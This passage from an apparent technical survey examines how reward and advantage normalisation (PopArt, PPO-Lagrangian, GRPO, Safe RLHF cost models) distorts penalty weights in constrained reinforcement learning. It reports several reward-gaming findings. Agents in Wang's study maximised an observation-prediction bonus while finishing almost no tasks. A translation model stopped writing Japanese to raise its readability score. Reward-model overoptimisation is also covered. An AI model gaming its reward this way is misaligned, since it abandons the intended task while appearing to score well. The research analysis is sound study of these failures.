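Some implementations divide by σ first and then clip to a wider interval, such as −10 to 10. When σ is 2, the penalty of 60 becomes −30 and is clipped to −10. When σ reaches 40, the same penalty becomes −1.5, which needs no clipping. Clipping therefore weakens the most severe penalties early in training, when an untrained agent is most likely to incur them.

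### PopArt and percentile scaling

DeepMind researchers introduced PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") in 2016 to try to do without reward clipping. The value network learns to predict a normalised return, and the algorithm converts the network's output n back into points with V = σn + μ, where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of returns.

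Changing μ and σ alone would distort the predictions the network has already learned, so PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at the same moment to keep its predictions in points the same. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network outputs 2 for some situation, which means a return of 10 + 5 × 2 = 20. If μ changes to 20 and σ to 40, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the output becomes 0, and the prediction is still 20.

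PopArt's effect on the penalty weight depends on what the algorithm passes to the policy. If the algorithm converts value predictions back to their original units before calculating A_R − λA_C, the weight keeps its meaning. Versions of PopArt that train one agent on many games also divide the advantages by σ, so that games with large scores don't dominate. Dividing only the reward advantage by σ makes the effective weight λσ again, while dividing the reward and cost advantages by their own σ makes it λσ_R/σ_C.

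DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it, measures spread differently. It uses the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the returns, smoothed over time, and divides the returns by this value, S, unless S is below 1. The lower limit stops the algorithm from magnifying noise when rewards are tiny. If a designer subtracted a separate cost penalty with weight λ from the scaled returns, without dividing the penalty too, its effective weight would be λ × max(1, S). The weight would stay at λ until S passed 1, then change with S.

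Rare disasters also affect percentiles differently from a standard deviation. If half of 100 episodes return 40 and half return 60 after the penalty is subtracted, the standard deviation is 10 and the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles is 20. If two of the episodes instead end in disasters worth −600, the standard deviation rises to about 92, and dividing by it shrinks the difference between a good and a mediocre episode about ninefold. The percentile gap stays at 20. With six disasters, however, the 5th percentile falls to −600 and the gap grows to 660. The learning signal of an agent whose accident rate hovers around 5% could therefore shrink and grow by a factor of more than 30, although smoothing would spread the change over many updates.

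DreamerV3 uses scaling so that one entropy weight can work across many tasks, and small differences in how a programmer applies the scaling matter. In a GitHub discussion from early 2023, a user reported that in tests a loss built on advantages made the agent explore far more than one built on returns, since the entropy term then counted for more. The agent's author replied that the two expressions have the same gradient and that the code uses the normalised advantage.

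### Standardised advantages in PPO

PPO usually also normalises advantages after collecting a batch of experience, by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is harmless here because it doesn't change which actions have higher advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of a policy update roughly independent of the reward scale.

Here σ is the spread of the advantages in one batch, so it can change between updates, and over time it may move in the opposite direction from the running σ of returns. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) describes how the spread shrinks towards zero as the policy converges and its attempts at the task all end similarly. Dividing by a number close to zero would magnify the remaining differences, so the method sets a minimum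 σ that grows with the average size of the returns.

When the penalty is added after the division, this shrinkage in the σ of advantages makes the agent less cautious. With λ = 3 and σ = 2, the delivery robot's effective weight is 6 and it chooses B. If σ falls to 0.5 as the policy settles, the effective weight falls to 1.5 and the robot chooses A, with 10 contacts. The running σ of returns had the opposite effect and made the robot too cautious late in training.

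The same 2026 paper argues against using one σ for a whole batch when the algorithm works with returns-to-go, the sum of rewards still to come at each step. Early in an episode this sum has many terms and usually varies a lot, while at the last step it contains a single reward. Normalising each time step by its own σ corrects the imbalance. But if a designer divided only the rewards this way, the contact penalty would have a different weight relative to the rewards at each step. In an episode of 100 steps with independent, equally variable rewards, σ at the first step is ten times σ at the last, so the agent would treat a contact at the start as ten times worse than the same contact at the end.

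### What Safety Gym's code and OmniSafe do

OmniSafe, a widely used library, stores experience between updates in a buffer. When the option to standardise reward advantages is on, the buffer subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The matching option for cost advantages only subtracts the mean, although it is named "standardized_cost_adv" and a comment in the source code describes "the same trick" for costs.

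The library's version of PPO with a multiplier, PPOLag, then combines the two as

(A_R/σ − λA_C)/(1 + λ)

leaving out the means. This is the second row of the earlier table, so the effective weight is λσ. The division by 1 + λ applies to both terms and leaves their ratio alone. It keeps the update from growing as the multiplier rises: at λ = 9, reward gets a share of 0.1 and cost a share of 0.9. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for robots that move among people, divides by 1 + λ for the same reason, to stabilise training.

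If the objective also includes an entropy bonus, the factor makes the bonus's effective weight α(1 + λ) relative to the standardised reward, so randomness counts ten times as much at λ = 9 as at λ = 0. SoNIC avoids this by holding the policy's entropy constant and leaving out the bonus, though its stated reason is that this worked better with large batches.

OmniSafe also offers a fixed penalty, but for this option the code subtracts the penalty coefficient times the cost from each reward before it calculates advantages and standardises them. A coefficient of 6 therefore still means 6 points per contact, while a multiplier of 6 in PPOLag means 6 standard deviations of reward advantage per contact. Reusing the final multiplier from a PPOLag run as a fixed coefficient would give a different trade-off unless σ happened to be 1.

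Separate OmniSafe settings normalise the rewards and costs themselves. If reward advantages are also standardised, dividing every reward by a constant has no effect on the policy, because σ shrinks by the same factor. The buffer never divides the cost advantages, so dividing the costs changes the trade-off between reward and cost.

The budget stays in its original units. OmniSafe adds up each episode's original costs, even if a normaliser has changed them, and PPOLag compares this total with the limit. A limit of 25 therefore still means 25 unsafe steps, while a change in σ changes the multiplier that training has to find. With the delivery robot and a budget of 4, the multipliers that produce B run from 0.67 to 2 when σ is 5, and from 0.08 to 0.25 when σ is 40.

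The documentation for Safety Gym's reference code is less clear. Ray and colleagues built their PPO on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching code, and their paper doesn't specify how they rescale advantages. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a third-party summary of the released code, lists reward normalisation among the common PPO features that the code omits, which rules out the running σ of returns. The best indirect evidence on advantages comes from *OmniSafe* (2023), which reports that its developers tested their algorithms in Safety Gym to confirm consistency with the original papers. The reference version therefore probably also divides only the reward advantage, but two programs can produce similar results without treating advantages identically.

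### Evidence on safety

No published experiment appears to have measured how switching reward normalisation on or off changes the cost under a fixed penalty weight, although an appendix or code repository may contain an overlooked one. The drift in λσ follows from the algebra, but nobody seems to have measured how much harm it causes in practice.

The nearest result comes from SafePO, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. According to its documentation, normalising observations consistently improved results, but normalising rewards did not always help, most noticeably on the speed-limited Hopper and Walker2d tasks. The documentation gives no numbers and doesn't specify whether the improvements were in reward, cost or both. In the 2020 study, by contrast, reward scaling more than doubled PPO's reward on Hopper and Walker tasks without a safety limit. One possible explanation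 is a shift in the effective weight, since SafePO combines advantages with the same formula as PPOLag. Another is that a speed limit keeps rewards in a range that needs less scaling.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces P3O, which adds a penalty with a fixed factor κ when cost exceeds a limit. The paper describes normalising the advantages to roughly a standard normal distribution "regardless of the tasks themselves", and reports stable learning over a wide range of κ. This would be consistent with normalisation removing the need to match the penalty to each task's rewards. But Wolf and colleagues found that a penalty on the excess alone tolerates overly large weights even without normalisation, so the stability may come from the form of the penalty instead. Running P3O over the same range of κ without normalisation would help separate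 the two explanations.

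## Standardising rewards within groups of sampled answers

The averages in the previous section cover a whole training run or a large batch. A method now common for training language models instead calculates a mean and standard deviation for each prompt, from a handful of answers. The effective weight on a safety cost can then differ between prompts within a single update.

### How GRPO scores an answer

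The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. Common group sizes are 8 and 16.
2. A checker scores each answer, for instance 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software standardises the scores within the group. The advantage of answer i is A_i = (R_i − R̄)/σ, where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.
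4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with the same kind of limit on the size of each update as in PPO.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The other answers to the prompt give an estimate of the expected score, so they replace PPO's value network. This saves a lot of memory for a large language model.

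With a single score per answer, the reward scale cancels out, as it does with a running σ. If each answer has both a reward and a cost, the result depends on when the software standardises.

### Combining first or standardising first

One option is to combine reward and cost into a single score, S = R − λC, and standardise that:

A_i = (S_i − S̄)/σ_S

The other is to standardise each signal on its own and then combine them:

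A_i = (R_i − R̄)/σ_R − λ(C_i − C̄)/σ_C

Suppose the model writes four answers. The first two are helpful and have a reward of 1, but the first is also harmful and has a cost of 1. The last two are useless and harmless. The table gives the advantages at λ = 1.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Combined first | Combined first, rewards × 10 | Standardised first, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | **0.89** | −0.73 |
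| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.42 |
| Effective weight on cost | | | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

If the software combines rewards and penalties before standardising, multiplying the rewards by 10 makes training encourage the harmful answer almost as strongly as the clean one, instead of discouraging it. If it standardises first, the advantages are the same at both scales.

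The last row comes from rewriting the combined score in terms of the standardised signals. With several costs, each with its own weight λ_k, the standardised cost k ends up with an effective weight of

λ_k · σ_Ck / σ_S

where σ_Ck is the standard deviation of cost k within the group. In the example σ_C is 0.433 throughout, while σ_S goes from 0.433 to 4.76 when the rewards grow. By the same formula, the weight on the standardised reward is σ_R/σ_S, which is 1.15 before the change and 1.05 after it. The ratio of the two weights falls by a factor of 10, as the rule for rescaling rewards predicts.

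### The shared denominator

As with the running σ, raising one penalty weight changes σ_S and so rescales the rest of the update. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* works out the size of this effect for several costs. Write N_R and N_k for the updates that the reward and cost k would each produce alone, before any division, and D for their weighted sum, λ_R·N_R − Σλ_k·N_k, where λ_R is a weight on the reward. The update is D/σ_S, and for a given group of answers it responds to a change in λ_k as follows:

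∂(D/σ_S)/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + D · Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S³

The first term is the effect the designer wants, a stronger push against cost k. The second term arises only because λ_k also changes σ_S. It contains D, so it depends on the reward and every other cost. If the software standardises each signal first, the response is −N_k/σ_Ck.

Applying the formula for effective weights to the four answers shows how large the side effect can be. The last column is for a second group with the same rewards but no harmful answers.

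| λ | Weight on cost | Weight on reward | Weight on reward in a group with no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 barely changes the weight on cost after standardising, and raising it from 2 to 10 lowers that weight. Within one group, a violation still offsets λ points of reward, because σ_S divides both reward and cost. The trade-off becomes distorted when the algorithm adds up groups. At λ = 10, a group with a harmful answer contributes almost nothing to learning the task, while a group without one trains the model on reward at full strength, however large λ is.

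### When the weight drops out

As in the last column of that table, standardising the combined score cancels a signal's weight whenever only that signal varies within the group. If all four answers have a reward of 1 and one is harmful, the advantages are −1.73 for the harmful answer and 0.58 for the others, whether λ is 0.01 or 100.

Wang (2026) describes an example in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, training language-model agents on simulated household tasks described in text. Finishing a task earned 10 points, and predicting the next observation correctly earned a small bonus. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus could change an episode's total by at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success. Yet every run that kept this bonus under standard GRPO collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly and finishing almost no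 tasks.

When every attempt in a group fails, all of them have the same task reward, and the bonus may be the main thing that varies. Attempt i's advantage then approaches

(s_i − s̄)/σ_s

where s_i is its bonus before weighting. The weight has disappeared. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in each case the final success rate was 1% or less. Fading the weight out during training didn't prevent the collapse on the schedule that Wang reports in detail, because the weight was still about 0.07 when performance turned. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to that of agents trained without the bonus.

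The cancellation is exact only when no other part of the reward varies within the group. Wang's agents also received a small penalty for invalid actions, which would dominate the advantages if the weight on the bonus were small enough. In the runs that collapsed, the agent could raise the signal without doing its task, so an accurate count of harm may not cause the same collapse. Wang is an independent researcher, and other groups have had little time to check the July 2026 results.

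A gridworld experiment in the Constrained GRPO paper shows a similar effect with a penalty. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal worth 1 point. A fifth of the tiles are lava, and stepping on one incurs a cost of 1. The agent also incurs a cost whenever its battery charge falls below 10%. With fixed weights and standardisation of the combined score, a lava weight of 0.01 reduced lava visits to nearly the minimum, and adding a penalty for low battery made no difference. With separate standardisation, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. A likely reason is that all eight attempts in a group often miss the goal early in training, so their combined scores differ mainly because of lava, and after standardisation a weight of 0.01 has as much effect as a weight of 1.

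The paper then replaced the fixed weights with multipliers and set a limit of 1% for each cost. With the combined score, both costs fell almost to zero early and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and much noisier, and after about 150,000 episodes the order of the goal and lava weights reversed. With separate standardisation, both costs rose to about the limit, which let the agent reach the goal more often. These results cover five random seeds.

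### What separate standardisation gains and loses

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyse the same choice for several rewards without a budget. When the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between reward i and the GRPO advantage is σ_i/σ_S, the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the summed reward. The reward that varies most therefore dominates training. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Standardising each reward first makes both correlations 0.71, and with K rewards each correlation is 1/√K. They also prove that, with this standardisation, multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the ranking of answers. The ranking can change under GRPO and under Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by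 the standard deviation.

In one experiment, language models translated English into Japanese and received separate scores for accuracy and readability. The readability scores varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability. Another language model preferred its translations to the untrained model's 36% of the time. When the two scores were standardised separately, the figure was 69%, and both scores rose slightly.

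*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method from NVIDIA, points out another way that adding rewards together before standardising them loses information. Suppose two answers each score 0 or 1 on correctness and on format, and one answer scores 0 on both. The other answer's total is higher by 1 if it meets one requirement and by 2 if it meets both, but standardising the totals gives the same advantages in either case. GDPO standardises each requirement's scores before adding them, so meeting both requirements counts twice as much as meeting one. It then standardises the sum again over the whole batch, so that adding more requirements doesn't make the updates larger. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge.

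Separate standardisation also has disadvantages, and they matter most for rare harms. If one answer in a group of G violates a safety rule and the rest don't, its standardised cost is

√(G − 1)

If only one answer in the group violates the rule, its standardised penalty is 1.73 in a group of 4 and 3.87 in a group of 16. If half the group violates the rule, the penalty for each violation is 1. In a group of 16, the same harmful answer therefore gets a penalty almost four times as large when the other 15 answers are safe as when 8 of the 16 are harmful.

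If no answer violates the rule, the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no information about harm. The same is true when every answer violates it, which is a worse problem because these are the prompts on which the model most needs correcting. For answers with a violation rate of q, the chance of either case is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

With 16 answers and a rate of 1%, about 85% of groups give no cost signal. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the formula for this share in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Their derivation is for correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra is the same for any signal that is 0 or 1. Using measured success rates on 215,608 maths problems, they found that 44% of groups of 8 would be all correct or all incorrect.

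They also calculate that if k of G answers are correct, the length of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, σ = √(k(G − k))/G. A single violation among 16 answers contributes 0.24 and an even split contributes 0.5. Without dividing by σ, the contributions would be 0.06 and 0.25. The division therefore increases the relative influence of rare violations, but groups with no violations still contribute nothing.

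Bay and Yearick explain that, in the limit of large groups, standardised training raises 2·arcsin(√p) on each prompt instead of the success rate p. For a violation rate q, the slope of this function is 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is 2 at a rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. The same small reduction in the rate therefore changes the objective about five times as much on a prompt with a 1% violation rate as on one with a 50% rate.

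The Constrained GRPO paper acknowledges that its method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. The effective weight is again λσ_R/σ_C, but here it varies by prompt. The policy can still stay within its budget, because the multiplier update compares the raw violation rate with the limit. But even if training settles at the limit, the policy may not achieve the highest reward possible within it.

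Weights on standardised rewards also don't translate reliably into priorities. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by about one percentage point or less, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to brevity being easier to learn, since the model learned to be brief within about 100 training steps but took much longer to improve its maths. Giving the length reward only to correct answers made the weights behave more predictably. With this rule, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

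### Driving, maths and a robot arm

The strongest test of Constrained GRPO is NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built from recorded scenes. A model with 3 billion parameters plans the next four seconds of driving. The benchmark's first stage uses real scenes, and the second starts the car from a displaced position in synthetic scenes, so that it has to recover. Each plan gets a score between 0 and 1 that averages measures such as progress and comfort, but a single at-fault collision or departure from the drivable area makes the score 0. The paper set a target of 99% for three requirements: no at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction. It compared this approach with several fixed weightings of the same signals.

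| Method | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, standardised first | **0.774** | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | **0.536** |

The best fixed weights were tuned to the starting model's weaknesses, with 80% of the weight on staying in the drivable area, and used separate standardisation. Even so, all four fixed-weight versions scored below the starting model. They made more progress along the route but left the drivable area more often, as the delivery robot does when its penalty is too small.

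When the combined score was standardised, the multipliers raised the weight on the drivable area almost to its maximum and lowered the weight on the main objective almost to zero. Progress still kept increasing, and the car never reached the target for staying in the drivable area. This would be expected if many groups had no violations, because the reward then counts at full strength whatever its weight. With separate standardisation, the car responded within about 1,000 training steps.

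PPO with multipliers did better in the second stage. It also avoided at-fault collisions more often, in 98.6% of first-stage scenes compared with 95.7% for Constrained GRPO, but it made less progress. GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it doesn't need a value network, which in this experiment was a second model of the same size. Neither method met all three targets on the test scenes, which are harder than ordinary driving.

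The paper also tested Constrained GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model earned reward for short answers, subject to minimum rates of correct answers, valid formatting and integer results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test.

| Model size (parameters) | Target | PPO with multipliers | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, combined first | Constrained GRPO, standardised first |
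|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 64.0 | **71.2** |
| 3 billion | 90 | 64.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 | **80.2** |
| 7 billion | 95 | **89.1** | 76.8 | 73.1 | 88.7 |

Separate standardisation beats the combined score at every model size, by 5 to 16 points. At 7 billion parameters, PPO with multipliers is slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO, but its answers average 328 tokens against 257. GDPO also standardises each signal separately but has no multipliers. At this size it cut answers to 127 tokens and was about 12 points less accurate than Constrained GRPO. None of the methods met its target for correct answers on the test. The paper reports that the models met their targets on the training problems and calls the difference a small shift, but at 3 billion parameters even the best method fell 10 points short on the test.

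*SafeDojo* (2026) also combines separate standardisation with a multiplier, for a robot arm that must move objects without touching obstacles. The robot practises inside a learned video simulator, where one network estimates progress and another estimates the chance of contact at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. On a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target object, the robot finished its task without a collision in 53.25% of attempts, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method. On a second set, with obstacles further along the path, the difference was only 0.12 percentage points.

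The multiplier's starting value made a large difference. On one task, the rate of safe success was 38% with a start of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The paper attributes this to training for only 20 to 100 policy updates, which leaves the multiplier little time to adjust. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier falls by only 0.01 per update even when an attempt has no predicted contact, so going from 0.6 to 0.2 would take at least 40 updates. In a separate comparison that started from 0.3, keeping the weight fixed lowered the rate of safe success only from 48% to 46% and raised ordinary task success from 60% to 68%. The predicted cost of the selected policy was about 0.10, half the budget. The multiplier may therefore have worked mostly like a tuned fixed weight.

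### Leaving out the division

The simplest way to avoid a changing denominator is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The advantage becomes (R_i − R̄) − λ(C_i − C̄), so λ deducts the same number of points per violation in every group and never cancels out. This change fixed Wang's agents. However, the effect of λ again depends on the reward scale, as it does without standardisation.

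Dividing by the standard deviation can also help. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the objective curves more sharply on prompts whose rewards vary more, so the division acts like a step size that adapts to each prompt. In the paper's maths experiments, it improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the versions were statistically indistinguishable. Liu and colleagues removed the division in a task that involved calling software tools, where correct tool use was worth between −3 and 3 points and correct formatting 0 or 1. The model learned to call the tools about as well as before but never learned the format, and 0% of its test answers were valid, against 76% with ordinary GRPO and 81% with GDPO. One possible explanation is that, without the division, the format reward had much less influence on the update because its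 range was a sixth as large.

Another option is to standardise the reward and then add an unstandardised penalty. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* does this for a hybrid vehicle that has to finish a trip with its battery near a set charge. It standardises a return that already includes ordinary penalties, then subtracts a further penalty equal to K times the size of the violation. This second penalty applies even when every attempt in the group misses the target, so such a group still provides a training signal. The paper proves that attempts that miss the target have lower advantages on average than attempts that meet it if K exceeds twice the largest standardised advantage divided by the smallest violation. If the largest advantage is 3 and the smallest violation is 1, K has to be above 6. Training raises K while too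 few attempts meet the target and lowers it otherwise. In simulation, the sustained rate of meeting the target was 75.4%, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a multiplier, and the method's return was within 3.7% of the best possible.

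## Learned scores for quality and harm in language-model training

Most of the scores so far came from fixed rules, such as a point for each correct answer. Nobody can write such a rule for whether an essay is good or a piece of advice is dangerous. Developers therefore train a neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Some also train a second network, the cost model, to predict which answers people will find harmful. They then train the language model on these networks' scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the quality and harm scores both come from trained networks, their units can change when the networks are retrained.

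### Why learned scores have no fixed units

Annotators usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(y₁) − R(y₂)))

Training adjusts the scores R until these probabilities match the annotators' choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the probabilities, and the zero point is arbitrary. Because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, the zero point can also differ between prompts.

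The scale of the scores has a meaning in the formula, but it depends on how consistently people choose. If 75% of annotators pick the better of two answers, the gap between the scores is ln 3, or 1.10. If 96% pick it, the gap is ln 24, or 3.18, almost three times as large for the same two answers. The wording of the instructions can affect this consistency. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that annotators agreed on 69% of comparisons when judging helpfulness alone, and on 62% when giving one overall preference.

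When annotators always pick the same answer, a wider gap between the two answers' scores always fits the data better, so the scores keep growing unless something limits them. Developers therefore often add a small penalty on the squared scores. For a single pair with a unanimous choice, the gap reaches about 3.9 with a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and about 2.1 with a coefficient of 0.1. Dai and colleagues trained their first reward and cost models without this penalty and their later ones with a coefficient of 0.01.

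Suppose a developer can choose among three ways for a chatbot to behave. The table gives the average scores per answer.

| Behaviour | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 4 | 3 |
| Answer carefully | 3 | −1 |
| Refuse often | 0 | −3 |

A penalty weight of 0.6 picks the careful chatbot, and so does a budget of 0 or of −1 on the average cost. The developer then retrains one of the two scoring models and keeps the old settings:

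| Change in the scores | Weight of 0.6 | Budget of 0 | Budget of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| Rewards × 3 | Answer everything | Careful | Careful |
| Costs ÷ 3 | Answer everything | Careful | Refuse often |
| Costs + 2 | Careful | Refuse often | Refuse often |

A fixed penalty weight stops working when either the reward scale or the cost scale changes, as expected from the rescaling rules. Adding a constant to every score has no effect on it, because each answer gets exactly one score and so all answers shift equally. A budget doesn't depend on the reward scale, but it does depend on where the cost's zero is set and, unless the budget is exactly 0, on the cost scale. So for a learned cost, a budget moves the problem of arbitrary units from the reward model to the cost model.

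Freezing the scoring models avoids the problem for as long as they stay useful. *Safe RLHF* published its final reward and cost models, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to fine-tune a small language model under a user-chosen threshold. A threshold means the same thing in two such projects only if both use the same cost model.

### A zero between harmless and harmful

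Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, gave the cost score a zero with a meaning. Their annotators did two jobs. They first labelled each answer harmless or harmful, counting it as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The cost model learned from both the harm rankings and the labels, with a training loss for each pair of

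−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w·C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l·C(y_l))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, y_w is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0.

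Multiplying every cost by a positive number b doesn't change which answers have costs above 0. It also doesn't change whether the average cost J_C meets a budget of 0, since b × J_C ≤ 0 whenever J_C ≤ 0. When Dai and colleagues removed the labels, they had no target for adjusting the multiplier, so the method used a fixed weight instead.

How well zero separates harmful from harmless answers depends on the cost model. In the first of three training rounds, the cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero, but in the later rounds only about 85%. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested the Safe RLHF cost model themselves and found an accuracy of 58%, against the 86% that Dai and colleagues report for their final cost model. On 1,000 answers, it caught all 534 harmful ones but also flagged 422 of the 466 harmless ones. Differences in the test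 answers or the cut-off might explain part of the gap.

Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons. In a toy example, annotators always rank one harmless answer as slightly worse than another, whose cost is −0.9. The comparison pushes the first answer's cost up, while its "harmless" label pushes it down. Five answers per prompt give ten pairs but only five labels, and Pandit and colleagues calculate that two comparisons per label push the first answer's cost to about +0.1, on the harmful side. But the loss published by Dai and colleagues counts an answer's label once for every pair it appears in. With one label per comparison, the same calculation gives −0.45, which is still harmless. The toy example therefore doesn't establish that the flaw is built into the method, though the error counts may point to a real problem.

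Like most budgets, a limit of zero applies only to the average. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score below zero, but settled for the average because they found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They lowered the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a cost of −3 corresponds to about a 5% chance that annotators would call an answer harmful. Unlike zero, though, a limit of −3 becomes stricter or looser when the cost model's scale changes. The penalty on squared scores, which began in the second round, probably shrank the scores, which would make −3 stricter than it would have been on the first round's scale. By the end of the third round, annotators judged 2.45% of the trained model's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model.

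Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole cost distributions instead of averages. Their rule, first-order stochastic dominance, requires the trained model to have no larger a share of answers above any given cost than a reference model. The rule is useful when cost units are arbitrary, because applying the same increasing function to every cost leaves the comparison unchanged. Stretching the scale, shifting its zero or bending it therefore can't change whether a model passes. Chittepu and colleagues enforce the rule approximately, through a calculation that uses the numerical costs, which may weaken this property in practice. The protection also depends on the reference model, since a harmful one sets a loose limit.

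### Seven fixed weights against a multiplier

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a fixed weight could do as well as a learned multiplier. They trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and one model with a multiplier adjusted during training. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the starting model's, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 produced helpful models that remained too harmful, while weights of 5, 10 and 100 produced less harmful models that were not helpful enough. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the multiplier. The range of weights that worked for these scores was therefore narrow, and the sweep may not have found it.

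The result has more than one possible explanation. In theory, a fine enough search should find a fixed weight close to the optimal multiplier, which would do about as well, but Dai and colleagues didn't try values between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. A multiplier can also be large while the model is still harmful and shrink afterwards, as their training curves show. This would help if the model improves faster that way than under a constant weight. The comparison covers one starting model with 7 billion parameters and relies on GPT-4 as the judge.

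The multiplier needed its own settings, which Dai and colleagues changed between rounds. They lowered its starting value from 1 to 0.5, then returned it to 1, and raised its step size from 0.01 to 0.04.

### Finding a limit by training too far

Many learned scores, such as readability, have no natural boundary between acceptable and unacceptable the way harm does at zero, so their limits have to come from measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained language models against an imperfect reward model, with a separate "gold-standard" model standing in for human judges. The gold-standard score can fall if training optimizes the imperfect score too far.

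*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) combines several learned scores into one reward and uses this turning point as the limit for each score. The model is rewarded for raising a score only up to its turning point. Multipliers replace hand-set weights. When the scores are correlated, their turning points depend on one another, so a developer can't find each one separately and combine the results.

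The cost of finding them is clearest from a later reimplementation, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). It proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a language model to maximise the reward model's score, without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.
2. Score its answers with a gold model during training, and note where the gold score starts to fall.
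3. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the most conservative turning point.
4. Train the final model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

The developer therefore has to spoil several training runs deliberately, and needs a better judge than the reward model. In a real project, that judge would be people or a stronger model. Moskovitz and colleagues reduce the computation required by searching for the turning points during a single run.

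A turning point is also expressed in one reward model's units. Suppose it was 6 under the old model, and a retrained model gives half the old score plus 1. The limit on the score should now be 4. A developer who keeps it at 6 lets training continue to the equivalent of 10 on the old scale, well into the region where quality declines.

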